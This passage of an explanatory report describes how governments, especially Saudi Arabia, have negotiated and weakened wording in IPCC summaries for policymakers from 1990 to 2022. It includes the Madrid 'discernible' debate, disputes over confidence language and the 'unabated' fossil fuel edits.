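# Government obstruction and bargaining in intergovernmental scientific assessments

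## What is an intergovernmental scientific assessment, and where do governments enter it?

An intergovernmental scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write under a mandate from governments, and it takes part of its authority from governments' involvement. The best-known producer is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) founded in 1988 and which has 195 member governments. In March 2023, government delegates met the panel's scientists in Interlaken, Switzerland, to agree a 36-page summary of its latest round of work, sentence by sentence. The session was due to end on a Friday. According to *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024), a study by four social scientists who followed the panel for five years, progress was so slow that governments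 considered reconvening later, and the session closed on the Sunday, 49 hours late and after two sleepless nights. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, reported that the final approval took place in a sparsely attended room because most delegates from developing countries had already left.

The text on the screen in Interlaken consisted of findings, which are statements of what the evidence shows, rather than treaty terms or decisions about what to do. The summary for policymakers (from here on, "the summary") presents an assessment's main findings in a few dozen pages. It is based on an underlying report, which runs to more than 1,000 pages for each of the IPCC's three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways of cutting emissions. A synthesis report,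 the subject of the Interlaken meeting, then combines the three. Ministers, journalists and treaty negotiators mostly quote the summaries, so a delegation that cares how a finding is presented to the world will care about the wording there.

Governments endorse summaries and underlying reports differently. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) defines "approval" of a summary as detailed line-by-line discussion that ends in agreement among the participating governments, in consultation with the authors. "Acceptance" of the underlying report means that governments consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced as a whole, without having gone through it line by line. In an intermediate procedure, governments "adopt" the longer text of a synthesis report section by section. Governments have several chances to shape the text before any of these steps.

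### From the election to the final draft

A cycle starts with the election of the bureau, the 34 people who will manage it. Under the election rules of the IPCC (2022), governments nominate the candidates and elect them by simple majority in a secret ballot, with one vote per government. Regional quotas divide the seats, with eight for Europe, seven for Africa and as few as four for South America. A government can canvass for its candidate, but it cannot block someone whom the majority wants. The posts matter because bureau members choose the authors, and each working group's two co-chairs, one of them from a developing country, oversee the drafting and later chair the approval.

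Leaked US diplomatic cables illustrate how governments compete for these posts. In 2008 the US government wanted an American to co-chair Working Group II, but not with an Iranian. Its diplomats approached the panel's chairman and several delegations, and assured the delegations that the United States would consider their preferences in return. The American candidate won, and an Argentine became the other co-chair.

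Governments next decide whether there will be a report and what it will cover. A scoping meeting of experts and officials drafts an outline of chapter titles with indicative bullet points, and the panel then agrees on the outline, schedule and budget. In *Governmental Approval*, the political scientist Kari De Pryck, who observed plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates testing how different audiences might read each term. Some have opposed the words "fossil fuel" at this stage, and others the phrase "Nationally Determined Contributions", the official name for countries' climate pledges. Governments can keep an awkward topic out of the headings this way, but they cannot decide what the authors will conclude, and the bullet points leave authors a lot of leeway in how they treat each subject.

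Governments also nominate authors. Under the report procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments, observer organisations and the bureaux themselves draw up lists of experts, and the bureau of the relevant working group selects from those lists. It may also pick other experts known through their publications. So a government cannot appoint an author, or keep a scientist out merely by declining to nominate one. Still, Hannah Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries of the fifth and sixth assessments, with the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplying 34%. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developing countries speak up so much at the approval because they have far less ability to shape the report before then.

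Once the authors are selected, they draft on their own, and governments return as reviewers. Only experts review the first draft, which governments receive for information. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review the second draft, and each government sends back one consolidated set of comments. Finally, only governments review the final draft of the summary. Authors must address every comment, and the IPCC later publishes their written replies to all comments on the first two drafts (IPCC, 2024).

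Writing teams do not have to accept government comments, but they use them to predict objections in the approval session, and O'Reilly and colleagues describe self-censorship as common at this point. In the sixth assessment, Working Group III prepared a figure on how feasible various ways of cutting emissions were. It drew hostile government comments, the literature behind it was fairly new to the panel, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about it, so they removed it from the summary before the approval session. It stayed in the more technical summary, which governments do not edit. Many governments never take part in the written review. In a survey that Hughes cites, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that answered had reviewed none of the products of two successive assessments, and she suspects the true share is higher.

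### Inside the approval room

An approval session normally takes about a week. Delegations sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium where the co-chairs sit with the current section's authors. Staff project the text on a large screen with tracked changes and colour each sentence by status: yellow while the plenary is discussing it, green once it has passed, and purple if the chair has set it aside for later.

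Delegates mostly ask what a term means, whether a sentence in the summary reflects the underlying report, why one point comes before another, and whether the confidence language is right. Confidence language is the set of fixed terms, such as "very likely" or "high confidence", that express how sure the authors are. Many delegates have scientific training. De Pryck judges that most government comments make the summary clearer, even though some are political.

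The authors judge whether a proposed edit still fits the evidence. Delegates may not add information that the underlying report has not assessed, so adding a claim is harder than cutting one. The IPCC's procedures give authors only modest power, providing that the heads of the chapter teams "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the report. In practice authors have more power, because, according to De Pryck, the panel would generally face severe criticism if it changed a statement without its authors' consent. Authors can also threaten to resign. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report, the threat of resignations made delegates "suddenly more cooperative", according to the philosopher John Broome, who was one of the authors. The two sides reached agreement the next day.

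But authors are under pressure too. They are tired and redrafting on the spot, and everybody in the room wants to leave with a document. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that governments had pushed the team into moderating some conclusions that the evidence supported, and wondered whether they had given in too much.

The co-chairs want to protect the text and to get it approved, and these aims can conflict. Their main tool is time. They decide the order of the sections, who will chair each one, and when governments will see the revised draft. Hughes explains that an early release lets governments study the text closely and prepare strong positions, while a late one can leave delegates complaining at the opening that they have had no time to read it. Experienced chairs told her that they go slowly at first, listen to everyone, and rely on the trust this earns when the deadline is close.

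De Pryck has traced the path of a single sentence through the plenary. The chair opens it for discussion, and if no delegation asks to speak, it passes. Otherwise, the authors respond and may offer new wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair can send them into a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are, the chair sets up a contact group, a scheduled side meeting in its own room run by two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Contact groups can last for days. The resulting wording goes back to the plenary, where delegations may object again. If they do, the remaining options are to record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

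All governments have equal standing in this procedure, but some have more staff than others. By Hughes's count, an average of 111 governments have attended the approval of a synthesis report, and most of the countries that have ever attended one sent a single delegate. One person cannot be in the plenary and a contact group at the same time, and would find it hard to stay awake through both nights of a session like Interlaken. Hughes also counted how often the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports on UN environmental talks, mentioned each government during the three working-group approvals of the sixth assessment. About 30 governments did most of the talking. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States together made 59% of the recorded interventions.

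### The consensus rule

Principle 10 of the Principles Governing IPCC Work (IPCC, 2013) requires the panel and its working groups to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" when taking decisions and when approving, adopting and accepting reports. If the body concerned judges that consensus is not possible, procedural questions are decided under the general regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. For reports, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Differences over science go in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session.

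Read literally, this wording gives no government a veto. But the body that must judge consensus impossible includes the objecting government, and the wording leaves unclear whether a disputed sentence stands once the objection is on record. In practice, participants have handled this ambiguity cautiously. O'Reilly and colleagues describe approval as requiring all participants to agree, and a chair with hours left will often find it quicker to add a caveat or delete the sentence than to go through a formal split.

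The threat of recorded dissent still puts pressure on both the authors and the objecting government. Authors and co-chairs dislike a footnote because it shows that consensus failed, but it may also name the country responsible, which that country usually dislikes more. In 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it faced being the only government in a footnote. According to De Pryck, delegates generally ask for their reservations to go into the minutes of the session instead, where fewer people will look. The United States did this in 2018 after the panel approved its special report on 1.5°C of warming. It stated in the meeting report that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings".

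### Acceptance of the underlying report

After approving the summary, the working group accepts the underlying report. Governments have much less power at this stage, since they may decline to accept the report but do not edit it. The lead authors remain responsible for its content, and its cover must state that it was accepted by the working group "but not approved in detail". The full panel then accepts the summary and report together. It can note substantial disagreements, but it cannot reopen the summary, because every government was free to attend the working group session that approved it.

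Changes to the summary can lead to changes in the chapters in one way. Under the IPCC's procedures, authors may still change an accepted report where this is necessary to make it consistent with the summary, and they must list such changes in writing. The procedures also require the summary to be consistent with the report, which protects the chapters as long as authors reject summary wording that the report doesn't support. If they accept a doubtful compromise late at night, they may have to change the chapters to match it.

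### Why governments received this role

The usual justification for having governments approve a summary is that it gives them ownership of the contents. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it hard to dispute the summary later, above all in negotiations under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that the panel's work informs. Rajendra Pachauri, who then chaired the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) similarly says that approval builds joint ownership of current knowledge by scientists and governments.

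Those are insiders' views, since one of Mach's co-authors had himself been a co-chair. De Pryck, who studies the panel from outside, agrees that government endorsement is one of the main reasons for its high legitimacy among policymakers. She also shows that governments' sense of ownership has limits. At the UN climate conference in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused to "welcome" the 1.5°C report, whose summary governments had approved line by line that October. Approval had made it awkward for them to say that the findings were wrong, but it had not committed them to act on the findings or even to welcome the report.

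The line-by-line procedure itself grew up piecemeal. Working Group I proposed a policy document in early 1989 and put it to a three-day meeting in 1990, which delegates from 35 countries attended together with authors, environmental groups and representatives of the oil and coal industries. Hughes reports that participants found it collegial and that they judged the text by scientific criteria. The other two working groups had a harder time, and the panel's attempt that year to agree an overall synthesis nearly collapsed. Tony Brenton, a British diplomat, recalled it ending at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates on the podium shouting at each other. (O'Reilly and colleagues attach his story to the Working Group I meeting. Hughes places it at the synthesis session, which took place in Sweden, and this fits better with the Swedish prime minister's opening address in the same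 recollection.)

The panel wrote down its first Principles in March 1991. They included the promise of best endeavours and the provision for recording differing views, but did not mention line-by-line approval. The 1993 version added that experts and governments would review the summaries, which would then go "to final line-by-line approval at a Plenary meeting" of the working group. Between the two versions, governments had negotiated and signed the climate convention, so a sentence in a summary could now help or hurt a country's position in ongoing negotiations.

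It took longer to learn what kind of summary could get through the approval procedure. John Houghton, the co-chair of Working Group I, once brought a 40-page summary to an approval session against his colleagues' advice, and delegates contested every line and sometimes every word. The 40 pages became a technical summary, and a shorter text replaced them. Industry and environmental lobbyists could suggest wording in 1990, but they lost that privilege during the second assessment, when the Working Group I co-chair asked observers to leave the speaking to governments.

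The 1991 consensus wording is still in force. The panel was due to review its Principles in March 2026, and a background document by the IPCC (2026) secretariat lists twelve topics that the bureau wanted to prioritise, including author selection and guidance on using artificial intelligence, but not the consensus rule. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments postponed the whole review to future sessions.

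### How other bodies divide the work

Several later assessments copied the IPCC's arrangement. The most similar is IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services, whose plenary of governments approves each summary line by line but only accepts the chapters. According to the guide to assessments that IPBES gives its experts, the process differs slightly before the plenary. Governments may send written comments, but these help the experts prepare and do not lead to a new draft. De Pryck notes that UNEP also asks its member states to approve the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook*, a periodic survey of the state of the environment.

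The expert panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, work differently. Under Article 6, governments convene the panels and set their terms of reference, and the panels report their conclusions back. Governments then bargain over how to respond to the conclusions, but not over their wording.

| Body | Summary | Underlying report |
|---|---|---|
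| IPCC | Governments approve it line by line | Governments accept it as a whole |
| IPBES | Governments approve it line by line | Governments accept the chapters |
| UNEP, *Global Environment Outlook* | Member states approve it | Experts write it, without line-by-line approval |
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | The experts settle it themselves | The experts settle it and report to the treaty's parties |

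A proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, would also depend on a scientific finding. Its supporters want the ban to last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely.

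## How have oil-producing states weakened IPCC summaries?

Saudi Arabia has tried to weaken IPCC summaries since the first ones in 1990, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside Kuwait or China. Its motive is fairly clearly financial. CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), a paper from a network of social scientists, quotes an analysis according to which the kingdom earns more for every year that climate action is delayed, and so benefits more from staying in the negotiations than from leaving them. On this view, even an objection that doesn't change the text is worth making if it takes up time.

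Reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin record which government asked for what in IPCC plenaries, but Hughes notes that they do not name countries when they report on contact groups and huddles, where delegates do most of their bargaining. Memoirs and leaks to journalists fill some of the gaps, but they sometimes contradict each other.

### 1990: one gas among many

At the first approval meetings, Saudi delegates tried to stop the text from singling out carbon dioxide among the greenhouse gases. They also questioned how confident the authors could be. Hughes finds that Saudi delegates did both in later assessments too, and that they are likely to make a request whenever the relevant terms come up.

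The distinction matters to an oil exporter because carbon dioxide comes mainly from fossil fuels, while much of the world's methane comes from farming. In *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years*, a journalist's history of Saudi climate diplomacy, Chemnick (2018) reports the campaigner Jeremy Leggett's complaint that the general word "emissions" made Cadillacs in Riyadh and subsistence rice farmers look equally to blame.

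It is hard to tell how much the delegation gained in 1990. Chemnick says it cast so much doubt on the first assessment that the panel felt obliged to publish a supplement two years later. But governments were negotiating the climate convention then and may well have wanted an update anyway. Saudi Arabia did not block the report but was among the last to drop its objections, which Chemnick describes as its usual practice.

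### Madrid, 1995: "discernible"

In 1990 the IPCC wrote that unequivocal detection of human-caused warming was unlikely for a decade or more. By November 1995, when Working Group I met in Madrid, evidence had accumulated faster than the panel had expected. The American climate scientist Ben Santer and his co-authors on chapter 8 of its report had compared observed temperature changes with the pattern that models predicted from greenhouse gases and sulphate particles. The draft summary reported growing evidence of a human effect on climate.

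Delegates from 96 countries had three days to agree on the wording. Mohammad Al Sabban, an economist from the Saudi petroleum ministry and the country's chief negotiator at the UN climate talks, led the main opposition. During the session, his delegation exchanged notes with Don Pearlman, a Washington lawyer whom Hughes identifies as the head of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby. Pearlman attended nearly every such meeting until his death in 2005, and people who were there told Chemnick that he proposed text and gave delegates talking points. At the Geneva climate talks in 1996, reporters watched him advise Saudi delegates on what to say, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and coal lobby feel the heat*. One researcher called the Saudis his "willing puppets", but their government depended on oil and had its own reasons to object.

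Al Sabban's most effective tactic was to stay away from negotiations. Santer organised a side meeting that ran through the night to find language everyone could accept, but no Saudi delegate came. The next day Al Sabban raised the same objections in the plenary, and he could reopen the compromise because his delegation had not been party to it. When Santer protested that the Saudis could have spoken up the night before, Al Sabban told him that an author's job was to serve the world's governments, not to have an independent opinion.

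It is hard to forbid delegations from skipping a side meeting and later asking to reopen the text agreed there, because a chair who refused these requests would also punish one-person delegations that cannot attend every side meeting.

Delegates spent much of the time on two sentences. Houghton, who co-chaired the session, published his recollection of both in 2008. In the draft, the first began "More convincing evidence for the attribution of a human effect on climate". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted "Some preliminary evidence" instead. They had a respectable argument, since Santer's team had used the words "preliminary evidence" about the same studies in the draft of chapter 8. The debate lasted an hour and a half, and every other delegate who spoke disagreed with them. The two governments got the word "recent" added, so that the approved sentence began "More convincing recent evidence".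 They also got a footnote recording their dissent, which they later asked to have withdrawn.

By Houghton's account, the draft second sentence was "The balance of evidence suggests human influence on global climate". Saudi Arabia thought "balance of evidence" was much too strong. For over an hour, delegates tried "weight" and "preponderance" for "balance", "indicates" and "points to" for "suggests", and several adjectives for the influence, including "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable". Very late, the British delegate suggested replacing "appreciable" with "discernible". Delegates applauded, and the approved text was "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

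*Madrid 1995*, by the historian Spencer Weart, gives a different account of the concessions. It describes "balance" and "suggests" as weaker words that the conference accepted to satisfy the Saudis, and it credits the panel's chairman, Bert Bolin, with proposing "discernible" after hearing it from the British delegate. In both accounts, "discernible" replaced "appreciable". This weakened the claim, because an appreciable influence is large enough to matter, whereas a discernible one need only be detectable. Still, Al Sabban had wanted no such sentence at all, and the adopted version went well beyond the 1990 conclusion.

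Santer told Chemnick that delegates who had shared the Saudis' doubts earlier in the week changed their minds, and that the Saudis gave in when faced with a footnote showing that they alone opposed the finding. Houghton's footnote concerned the other sentence and also named Kuwait, and neither government wanted to remain named in a footnote.

Houghton thought the science had survived the plenary. He was relieved to have made no unsatisfactory compromises and found the result clearer than the draft. Trenberth, one of his lead authors, disagreed. In *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final (Fifth) Plenary*, he wrote that Houghton had panicked and that all the wording agreed in the last few hours was the Saudis', despite overwhelming support for alternatives. He complained that the meeting kept stopping to look for language that would satisfy everyone, even with 93 countries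 on one side and two on the other.

Trenberth mostly lost text that people rarely quote. A highlighted list of what was new since 1990 was removed, and section headings that should have carried a message became flat statements. He had suggested "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to mask global warming", meaning that particles from pollution hide some of the heating, and most people in the room liked it. The approved heading, which is true but would mean little to a minister, was "Anthropogenic aerosols tend to produce negative radiative forcings".

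The late hour helped the objectors. The interpreters left at about eight in the evening, and about a third of the delegates left too because they could not follow the discussion without them. The Saudis then argued that the meeting had no quorum, although no quorum rule existed. They also argued that it no longer represented the world's nations, which was true by then. Houghton closed the session at 12:20 a.m., ten minutes before the building was due to shut.

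The argument over chapter 8 continued after Madrid. Before the session, several governments, especially the United States, had pointed out that the chapter's opening summary did not quite match its conclusions, and the meeting accepted their requests for revisions. When the revised chapter came out in 1996, the Global Climate Coalition accused the panel of fraud. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, alleged in the *Wall Street Journal* that the authors had altered the chapter after its approval. Houghton and his colleagues answered that they had followed the panel's rules throughout. The careless drafting had already given Saudi Arabia the word "preliminary", and correcting it then looked like tampering.

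### 2007: attacks on confidence language

Twelve years later the panel was ready to write that rising greenhouse gas concentrations from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, which it defined as a probability above 90%. In its 2001 assessment it had used "likely", or above 66%.

At the Paris session of Working Group I, China and Saudi Arabia asked for "likely" again, or for "increasingly" before "very likely". Fourteen governments and the authors opposed them, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 January* (2007). The Belgian delegate remarked that this was a summary for policymakers, not by policymakers. The co-chair, Susan Solomon, and the Australian delegation then pointed out that a footnote could record one country's disagreement. "Very likely" stayed in, and the two governments settled for a footnote that named nobody and stated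 that "consideration of remaining uncertainty is based on current methodologies". That is true of any assessment, so they gained very little for giving up a serious objection.

They had more success against a sentence comparing human and solar influences on the climate. The draft said in bold type that the warming effect of human activity since 1750 was likely to be at least five times that of changes in solar output. It was the summary's plainest reply to people who blamed the sun for warming. The best estimates were 1.6 and 0.12 watts per square metre, a ratio of about thirteen, but the authors had cautiously chosen five to allow for the error bars. Japan asked why they had not chosen ten. China and Saudi Arabia said that the levels of confidence behind the two estimates could not be compared, and asked for the sentence to be deleted. Britain, France, Germany and New Zealand wanted to keep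 it. A contact group failed to agree, and the sentence was dropped after Solomon proposed removing it late on the last night.

Working Group II met in Brussels two months later, and the same two governments again got their way. The draft stated with "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems on all continents and in some oceans. China, with Saudi support, wanted "high confidence". The authors explained that they had chosen the higher rating because several independent lines of evidence agreed, and each deserved high confidence by itself. China replied that its delegation's scientists disagreed.

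The plenary returned to the question early on Friday morning, after the session's scheduled end on Thursday and only hours before a press conference. The authors asked to record a formal protest and, if "very" was deleted, to add a footnote giving their own view. The United States suggested dropping the confidence level and keeping the rest of the statement, while Japan supported the footnote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007) records that the approved text included neither a confidence level nor a footnote. Some newspapers reported that a lead author walked out, though Hughes notes that accounts differ.

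Without a stated confidence level, the sentence might seem more certain to a lay reader. But the authors could no longer tell readers how sure they were, even though a large majority of the governments that spoke had backed them. This may have happened because the footnote under discussion in Brussels would have shown the authors dissenting from their own summary, which was no threat to China or Saudi Arabia. The footnote threatened in Paris would have exposed the objecting governments.

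### 2018: the game of chicken

Governments met in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018 to approve the panel's special report on 1.5°C of warming. The Saudi delegation began by complaining that the revised draft had arrived only the day before, and several developing countries agreed. The Saudis then asked for an opening paragraph on gaps in knowledge. The European Union thought such a general qualifier unusual, and Saint Lucia objected that the authors had surveyed 6,000 studies. The meeting accepted a compromise from Jim Skea, a co-chair, who proposed replacing the general warning with one sentence to tell readers that the summary identified gaps where they arose.

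Delegates next discussed a draft paragraph on extreme weather. It stated that heat extremes and heavy rainfall had changed measurably over a period with about 0.5°C of warming, and inferred that each further half degree might bring more such changes. Saudi Arabia asked to delete the paragraph because it relied mainly on one source, and later offered to accept it without the inference. Germany, France, Angola and several island states resisted this unless the point appeared elsewhere, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018), a comparison of drafts and final text for Third World Network, reproduces the approved paragraph, which keeps the observed trend, cites "several lines of evidence", and omits the inference.

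Saudi Arabia benefited from that change, but its complaint about the single source had some merit. Elsewhere in the same summary, the authors lowered a rating from high to medium confidence after questions at the meeting, because the claim came from one paper without statistical analysis.

The longest fight concerned countries' climate pledges, the Nationally Determined Contributions (NDCs). Saudi Arabia led a call to delete every reference to them. AFP, the news agency, described the disputed passage as one that stressed sharp cuts in fossil fuels, but the paragraph itself does not mention them. Its message was that existing pledges would miss the 1.5°C goal:

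| Part of the paragraph | Draft of 30 September | Approved text |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | "The current NDCs" | "current nationally stated mitigation ambitions" |
| Emissions in 2030 | 52–58 billion tonnes | Unchanged |
| Would this limit warming to 1.5°C? | No, even with very challenging cuts after 2030 | Unchanged |
| What avoiding an overshoot requires | Emissions must start to fall "well before 2030" | Unchanged |

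*S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report* (AFP, 2018) describes a dispute over a Saudi objection that six hours of talks failed to resolve on a Saturday morning, when the session was already in overtime. The chair adjourned, warning that the report was at risk, and a huddle also failed to end the dispute. "It was a game of chicken," a participant told AFP. When the plenary resumed, Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection just before the chairs could record it in a footnote.

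It is unclear whether delegates changed the label in exchange for Saudi Arabia backing down or had already agreed to the change. Either way, they left the finding unchanged.

*New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018) quotes the reasons the Saudi delegation gave at the closing plenary. The delegation argued that governments had decided not to include the pledges when they scoped the report in 2016, and that the rules for the pledges were still under negotiation in the UN climate talks. It also said that an IPCC product "should be policy neutral, not policy prescriptive". Saudi Arabia had its substantial disagreement noted in a closing statement rather than beneath the paragraph.

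A year later, the draft summary of the panel's report on the oceans contained the phrase "This assessment reinforces findings in IPCC Special Report on 1.5 C". Saudi Arabia objected and the phrase was removed, according to The New Arab's *Oil giant Saudi Arabia 'attempted to block' UN climate change report*. The removal did not affect the summary's own findings, but it took away support for the 1.5 C report, which the kingdom was trying to play down.

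### 2022: "unabated"

In March and April 2022, Working Group III met online for two weeks to approve its summary on ways of cutting emissions. By then Saudi delegates had mostly stopped contesting whether people were warming the planet. They were concerned with what the summary implied about fossil fuels and pressed for the word "unabated", which describes fossil fuels burned without substantial capture of the resulting emissions. Hughes counted seven recorded interventions in which they did so. In one, they wanted the text to refer to avoiding "unabated" fossil fuel emissions rather than "displacing" fossil fuels.

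A call to reduce fossil fuels means selling less oil, but if the call covers only "unabated" fossil fuels, countries can also meet it by installing carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide and puts it underground.

Other requests from the same session were similar in kind. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's reporters, Templeton, Davenport and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of the 56th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recorded what became of several:

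| Saudi request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Insert "unabated" before "emissions-intensive infrastructure" | Accepted |
| Add "or removed" to a sentence on emissions that policies had avoided | Accepted |
| Replace "emissions pricing" with "economic instruments" | Accepted |
| Soften a caption on renewables competing with fossil fuels | Accepted, with the words "could" and "in 2020" |
| Mention abatement technologies beside low-emission technologies in the introduction | France and Germany objected; the text became "varied types and levels of mitigation efforts" |
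| With India, drop the emissions "gap" between pledges and climate goals | The authors kept the term as well established |

Saudi delegates also still objected to the word "carbon." With American support, they asked to change "low-carbon" technologies to "low-GHG" technologies. They also asked to change "carbon" markets to "emissions" markets.

Oil-producing states gained more on carbon capture. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* compared the approved summary with a draft of 16 March. The approved version added "unabated" to references to moving away from coal, oil and gas, and its warnings about the risks and feasibility of removing carbon dioxide from the air were milder. It also had a new section on carbon capture and storage, including the statement that the technology "could allow fossil fuels to be used longer, reducing stranded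 assets", meaning wells and power stations that lose their value before they wear out.

European governments had opposed the Saudi position, and people close to the talks described the kingdom as isolated, yet it got much of what it asked for. The authors also kept much of their text, and the approved version still calls for "a substantial reduction in overall fossil fuel use". The passages quoted by Third World Network describe a net-zero energy system as one with minimal unabated fossil fuels and carbon capture on any fossil use that remains. Saudi Arabia had secured only limited room for continued oil and gas production.

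Not every change can be credited to a single delegation. A campaigner from ActionAid told Climate Home News that the United States kept silent on CCS and seemed happy to let the Saudis be "the bad guys". That is not quite accurate, since Templeton and colleagues recorded an American request to explain that CCS was small partly because it lacked commercially viable projects. But it is reasonable to suspect, as Hughes does, that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can let Saudi Arabia raise the objections and take the resentment they cause.

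Saudi Arabia also contested the timetable. On the first day it asked for no more than three plenary sessions a day. Ten days later, with less than a fifth of the work complete and one scheduled day left, the co-chairs added a fourth. Saudi Arabia objected together with Brazil, China, Ecuador and South Africa, many of them citing exhaustion, while eleven governments supported the co-chairs. When Skea announced that the meeting would run around the clock in four-hour cycles until it finished, Saudi Arabia objected again. He overruled it, saying that the least painful course was to get the job done quickly. Delegates were certainly tired, and their objections don't establish their motives. But each hour cut from the schedule would also have made the next amendment harder to refuse.

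### Why the target moved

The simplest explanation is that Saudi Arabia lost the argument over the cause of warming. In the same Paris session that kept "very likely", governments agreed to call the warming "unequivocal", and each later report made the physics harder to dispute. Hughes describes a change in attention rather than effort, in which a country that accepts it has lost some arguments turns to the next concepts that could shape the climate negotiations. After the 2015 Paris Agreement set temperature goals, those concepts were about which fuels and technologies could meet those goals.

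Limiting statements in IPCC summaries to "unabated" fossil fuels, meaning those used without capturing their emissions, suited Saudi economic policy. The kingdom draws more than half of its government revenue from oil and gas, Climate Home News reported, and it now promotes a "circular carbon economy" in which technology cuts emissions while oil production continues.

Diplomatic embarrassment also played a part. After the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, Al Sabban's analysis led the Saudi government to expect little support for the resulting accord, and ministry officials were unpleasantly surprised when many countries signed up. According to a leaked US cable that Hughes cites, the assistant petroleum minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, told American diplomats that Saudi Arabia needed a way to "climb down" and hinted that Al Sabban would not keep his post for long. Al Sabban stayed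 until 2012. By the sixth assessment, a younger team with many women, led by Malak Al Nory, had replaced his all-male delegation. Hughes reads this as a deliberate attempt to win back influence.

The IPCC's procedure probably also favoured the new approach. Authors can refuse to change "very likely" to "likely" because the change contradicts their chapters. They have weaker grounds for refusing to add "unabated", since the chapters do assess carbon capture and the sentence is usually still true with the word added. Hughes observes that such additions can make a text less clear when delegates attach them to every mention of a term, but no single addition is an error that authors could cite.

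Saudi delegates have always given reasons that the panel's rules allow: uncertain science, thin sourcing, a breach of the agreed outline, or a lack of neutrality between technologies. Every delegation has to argue in these terms, so the stated reasons alone are not enough to distinguish obstruction from honest criticism. The delegates' conduct is better evidence, especially their boycotts of side meetings and repeated objections to text that others had already settled. At Interlaken in 2023, Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, according to Quartz's *The world's top climate negotiators can't end a meeting*. In March 2026, it joined India in asking the panel to delay its next major report until 2029, after a crucial UN climate conference in 2028, according to The Star's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026).

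## Which other governments bargain over the text, and do any strengthen it?

Many governments besides oil producers bargain over IPCC summaries. China and India protect their positions in the climate negotiations, the United States resists some text on finance and technology transfer, and beef-exporting countries have objected to findings about diets. European and small island states often ask for stronger wording than the authors drafted, and the authors sometimes refuse.

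### Berlin, 2014: whose emissions were growing?

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the Working Group III summary for the fifth assessment. The authors had classified countries as low, lower-middle, upper-middle or high income, following the World Bank. Upper-middle-income countries, which included China, accounted for about three quarters of the growth in global greenhouse gas emissions from 2000 to 2010. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that compared a leaked draft with the approved text, noted that by 2010 these countries emitted almost as much as the high-income group.

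This was awkward because of how the climate convention divides countries. In 1992 it listed the industrialised countries in Annex I and expected them to lead in cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for those countries only. In 2011 governments decided that the next agreement, due in 2015, would apply to everyone, but they had not settled how much each country would have to do. China, India and Brazil wanted to keep the 1992 division. A figure showing fast-growing emissions in countries that were no longer poor would have helped the governments that wanted to replace it. Saudi Arabia was also in an awkward position, since the World Bank classed it as a high-income country while the convention left it outside Annex I.

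The result depended heavily on which year's incomes the authors used to sort countries. China was in the upper-middle-income group based on its 2010 income, but using 2005 incomes would have moved it, and most of the decade's growth in emissions, to the lower-middle-income group. No country's emissions would have changed, but readers might have drawn a different conclusion about whether the countries behind the growth could afford to cut them. *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, three of the report's authors, discusses the politics of such choices.

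### The argument over income groups

China had raised the problem before the session. In a written comment that the IPCC later published, it argued that countries move between income groups as they grow, so the groups are not comparable and the trends are unreliable. It asked for five world regions instead, which the full report and earlier assessments had used.

Raman's *Developing countries express reservations over UN climate change report* quotes the Saudi version, which was more technical. The delegation said that income per person often correlates with emissions, and that this relationship can be compared across regions but not across groups defined by income. It also said that keeping countries in fixed groups while their circumstances changed would introduce "significant distortions".

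They had a point, because sorting countries by their income at the end of a decade puts the fastest-growing economies in higher groups. Fast growth usually brings higher emissions, so part of the pattern comes from the sorting. But the Saudi delegation overstated the problem. Rich countries emit more per person than poor ones whichever year one picks, and it is reasonable for a summary to include this. The Annex I division, which the delegation recommended instead, takes even less account of how countries have grown, because its membership has barely changed since 1992.

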